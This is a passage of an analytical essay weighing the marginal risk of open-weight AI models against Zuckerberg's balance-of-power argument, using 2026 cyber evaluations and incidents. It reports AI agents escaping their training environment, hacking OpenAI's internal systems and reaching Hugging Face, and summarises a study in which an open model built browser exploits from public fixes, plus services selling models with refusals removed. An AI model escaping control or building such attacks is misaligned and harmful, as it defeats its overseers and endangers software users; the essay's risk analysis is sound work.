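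Zuckerberg is asking about marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The harm without it includes what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and existing open models. A model capable of serious harm can still have a low marginal risk if the people likely to misuse it could get equivalent help elsewhere for about the same money and effort.

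Zuckerberg's comparison works best for a model that answers factual questions. It works much less well for GLM-5.3, because a search engine cannot spend a day looking for unknown flaws in a browser and turn them into a working attack. Even for factual questions, a model can add to the risk by combining scattered information, explaining it to a novice and correcting the novice's mistakes. Whether it does so has to be tested, even when each piece of information is public.

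A search engine is also no longer the only relevant comparison. Once GLM-5.3 was public, another developer could argue, and may well be right, that releasing a model with similar hacking abilities would add little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* warns, however, that small increases can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but the total will have risen by 63%. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release also permanently raises the baseline for judging the next one.

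Some critics of restrictions argue that dangerous abilities will spread whatever any one developer does. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on better cybersecurity. This argument has some merit, since AISI, the British institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by only four to seven months. But even a short delay can be useful. Anthropic says that the organisations it gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available.

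Other defences also affect marginal risk. A model that helps design a dangerous virus adds less risk if companies that make DNA screen orders and refuse to produce the necessary sequences. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists such screening among measures that could make society more resilient, but it found little evidence of how well these measures work against risks from AI. A developer that relies on them to justify a release is therefore guessing how well they work.

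Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and most reports of that autumn's AI-assisted attacks came later. Attacks are also harder to attribute to open models, because a closed model's developer may find criminal misuse in its logs and publish a report, whereas Z.ai has no logs from the copies that other people run.

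## The argument from balance of power, and the cyberattacks of 2026

Under the whole-world reading, the claim depends on whether open models prevent more harm than they add. Zuckerberg argues that they protect people through a balance of power, since well-intentioned people can use the same models as malicious people and have more resources.

### Zuckerberg's argument

In 2024 Zuckerberg was mainly thinking about criminals. Time quoted his argument that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. Computing power limits how much work a model can do, so someone with a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model to look for flaws or watch for intruders.

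Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, which Meta published, repeats this argument and adds that defenders will sometimes also have more advanced models. It treats governments, companies and AI itself as threats, as well as criminals. He argues that if a few laboratories train powerful models and keep them to themselves, no other system will be able to check those models. He would rather many people and businesses had AI agents that serve different goals and compete with one another.

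Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had an AI with superhuman hacking ability, that person could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had it, he expects that systems would become more secure than they are today, because the same AI would help to harden and update them.

The experiment leaves out the cases between its two extremes. Defenders could get the ability first and repair the most important systems before everyone else has it, which is roughly what Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. Zuckerberg himself recommends something similar. He wants laboratories to give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can find and fix flaws early, and he accepts that it may need "some period of advantage". During that period, unequal access makes defenders safer.

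Zuckerberg also assumes that somebody will use the AI to repair each system. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody had much reason to attack them. It argues that AI will make them worth attacking, that they will probably invest more only after suffering substantial damage, and that AI's improvements to defence offset only a limited part of the danger. Zuckerberg's prediction is mostly about the long run, when AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Even if he is right, the years before then could be very bad for a small hospital.

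### How similar the models are

The strongest models are still closed, so "everyone has similar models" is true only after a delay. The UK's AI Security Institute measured that delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute gave models 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained novice could do to ones that need an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, was about five months behind.

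The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. An attack on one simulated company network of about 20 machines required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the results from its tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks. The networks also had no defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

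Together, the tests put the best open models four to seven months behind closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026.

It is less clear that the gap is still closing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while CAISI had estimated about four. They used different tests, so the higher estimate does not show that the gap grew. In October, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general ability but did much worse on some other tests (Lambert, 2026, with co-host Florian Brand, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality,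 and Muse musings*). Moonshot kept the model to itself for two weeks and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

When open models trail the best closed ones by several months, they are a weaker check on the laboratories that own the closed models, but defenders have time to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to download. Closing the gap completely would therefore advance one of Zuckerberg's two aims and set back the other.

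### Computing power and the number of targets

Zuckerberg's second premise, that defenders have more computing power than criminals, is probably true of all defenders combined. But they have to divide that power among millions of systems, while an attacker can choose one. A government's data centres do not protect a water company unless somebody uses them to examine that company's software and then installs the fixes.

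Attacks can also be cheap. At advertised prices, one run through AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models AISI matched them against. Attackers don't need their own hardware, since Lambert and Brand linked to two services that sell access to open models with their refusals already removed.

Modern software has several layers of protection, and an attacker may need a different flaw to get through each, so a defender can stop the attack by fixing any one of those flaws. The common claim that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to repair them all, is therefore too simple. Defenders also benefit from scale, since one repair to a popular program can protect everyone who installs the repair. Sharing models helps defenders, especially small software projects that could not otherwise afford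 a security team. How far the help outweighs the harm depends a lot on how quickly repairs reach users.

### Biology

Giving everyone a capable model might make software safer because software can be updated, but nobody can update people's immune systems in the same way. However quickly AI develops a vaccine or drug, researchers still have to test and manufacture it, and doctors have to give it to people. More computing power would help much less with those steps than with the research.

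Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risks because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear. He also proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments.

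Waiting for examples is reasonable if the first ones are small and developers can respond to them. But a developer cannot withdraw published weights, and the first example might be a pandemic. Controls on materials and faster approval are sensible, but they work equally well if the weights stay private. The record of few attacks also mostly covers people who had no capable AI to help them.

### Protection against domination

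Protecting people from criminals is a different aim from protecting them from domination by a government or company. Zuckerberg finds it reassuring that large institutions have more computing power, because they can restrain criminals, but the same advantage would help an oppressive government restrain its citizens. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a related objection to the 2024 essay, telling Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to keep power.

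Releasing a model's weights does not distribute computing power. Zuckerberg himself worries that an AI system able to improve itself could use a fraction of the world's computers so efficiently that it had more intelligence than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies to build enough capacity to keep up, and to devote most of it to ordinary people's goals. Those people would then depend on choices made by a few companies, which is close to the situation he wants to avoid.

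Defenders do not generally need to have a model's weights to benefit from it, so wide access to closed models would provide much of the protection against criminals. A software project could use a closed model to find and repair its own flaws, and the developer could ban customers who used it for attacks. Some defenders would lose out, including those who cannot send confidential data to another company and those whose legitimate work looks too much like hacking.

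Closed access is much weaker protection against domination, because a company or government can withdraw it. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a jailbreak prompted the Trump administration to impose export controls on them, according to Techdirt. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) describe the order as barring foreign nationals anywhere from Anthropic's most advanced models. They also complain that Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when customers used it to improve someone else's model, and they see open models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI.

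This supplies the further premise that Zuckerberg's case needed. An app that a billion people use does not give them much independence if a government or the app's owner can switch it off. Downloaded weights would keep working, so people would have a fallback, but they would not be equal to the owner of a large data centre and a better model. The weights also give customers an alternative and critics something to examine. These are useful checks on a company, but unlike courts, regulators and elections, they cannot compel it to do anything.

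### The defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders. The first open model to come close to it at writing exploits was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed the model's weights for two weeks from 14 August, which puts their release at about 28 August. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also lists the release under August. The selected defenders had Mythos Preview for a little over 20 weeks before the GLM-5.3 weights were released.

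During the head start, somebody had to find each flaw and write, test and release a repair, and then everyone using the software had to install it. An organisation that installs updates once a month would have had four or five opportunities before GLM-5.3 came out, while one that does so twice a year might have had none. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that early users found therefore indicate how much work the head start made possible, but they don't measure how many systems were safe by the end of August.

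Defenders also have a twenty-week head start on flaws they found early. They have much less time once a repair is published, because the repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Programmers call the time between a repair's publication and its arrival on users' computers the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

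Mozilla develops its Firefox browser's code in public, so fixes can be visible before the version containing them is ready. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to find an attack on each version, using only the information available when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

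Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including preparing a realistic test environment. Firefox now ships an update every week. If an attacker has an exploit after two days and the next version arrives after seven, the attacker has five days to use it, and longer against anyone who delays the update.

The results also show why one flaw may not be enough for an attack to succeed. Firefox's other protections stopped GLM-5.3 even after it could read and change the browser's memory, so it had to add further stages to its attack. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Google Chrome with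 GLM-5.3 and failed, but they warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

Epoch's researchers paid companies to run GLM-5.3 for their attacks, so they did not need a private copy of the weights. They described the work as a security exercise and met no refusals or other safeguards from any provider, including Z.ai. A closed model with equally weak monitoring would have been just as useful to them. But open weights make stronger monitoring less effective, because attackers banned by one provider can go to another or run the model themselves.

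Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and releasing them faster. Closed software is only partly protected from the same method, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from compiled Windows programs without the source code.

### Hugging Face

The best-known defensive use of an open model came after closed models attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026) recounts that a group of AI agents broke into the site in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI was training the models when they escaped their training environment, hacked OpenAI's internal systems and eventually reached Hugging Face. The episode unfolded over many weeks.

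The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic cited in the same article, calls that overstated. Zuckerberg cites the incident as evidence that companies rely on widely available models to patch vulnerabilities.

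It is good evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, even when it is some months behind the best closed ones. It would be stronger evidence for publishing weights if a closed model could not have done the same work, but Zuckerberg does not claim that. The attack more directly supports his warning about closed laboratories, because OpenAI had kept its weights private and its models still harmed outsiders, who had no opportunity to examine them.

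### Lambert's prediction

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued from the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than a sudden change in the kind of risk. He argued that people who feared open models had made a testable prediction of unprecedented harm and were "set up to be wrong".

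Later that month, developers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including ones known as PHP2Shell and GitLab, that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He thought "fine" understated the expensive and difficult changes the software industry would have to make. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

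Whether Lambert's opponents were wrong depends on the opponent. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". By the end of October there was little sign of the disaster Wiblin described, but Anthropic's warning was still quite plausible.

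Disclosures are also a poor measure of harm, because a flaw that a defender reports before any attack counts the same as one discovered after an attack. Lambert notes that security teams were under strain and interprets this as the system working.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Lambert also noted a rise in reports of actual hacks during October. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He did not consider the Binance case good evidence of new harm to society, because the crypto industry has a long history of hacks.

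Lambert had expected roughly this pattern of more incidents without a collapse, though the increase fits less well with his view in early October that little had changed. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to those running large digital products, but that this could change. If it did, the organisations described in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* would be among the most exposed.

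Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of attacks that depended on open weights. The rise in attacks came within about two months of GLM-5.3's release, which suggests a link, but attackers could already download GLM-5.2 or buy access to closed models. According to Blanco, Lambert observed in early October that most known AI-assisted attacks had been publicly attributed to closed models. That record is skewed toward closed models because attacks that use private copies of an open model are harder to attribute.

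Even a complete list of the models used would not show how much harm open weights had added. Without open models, some of the criminals who used them might have managed with closed ones, while others might have found those too expensive or lost their accounts partway through.
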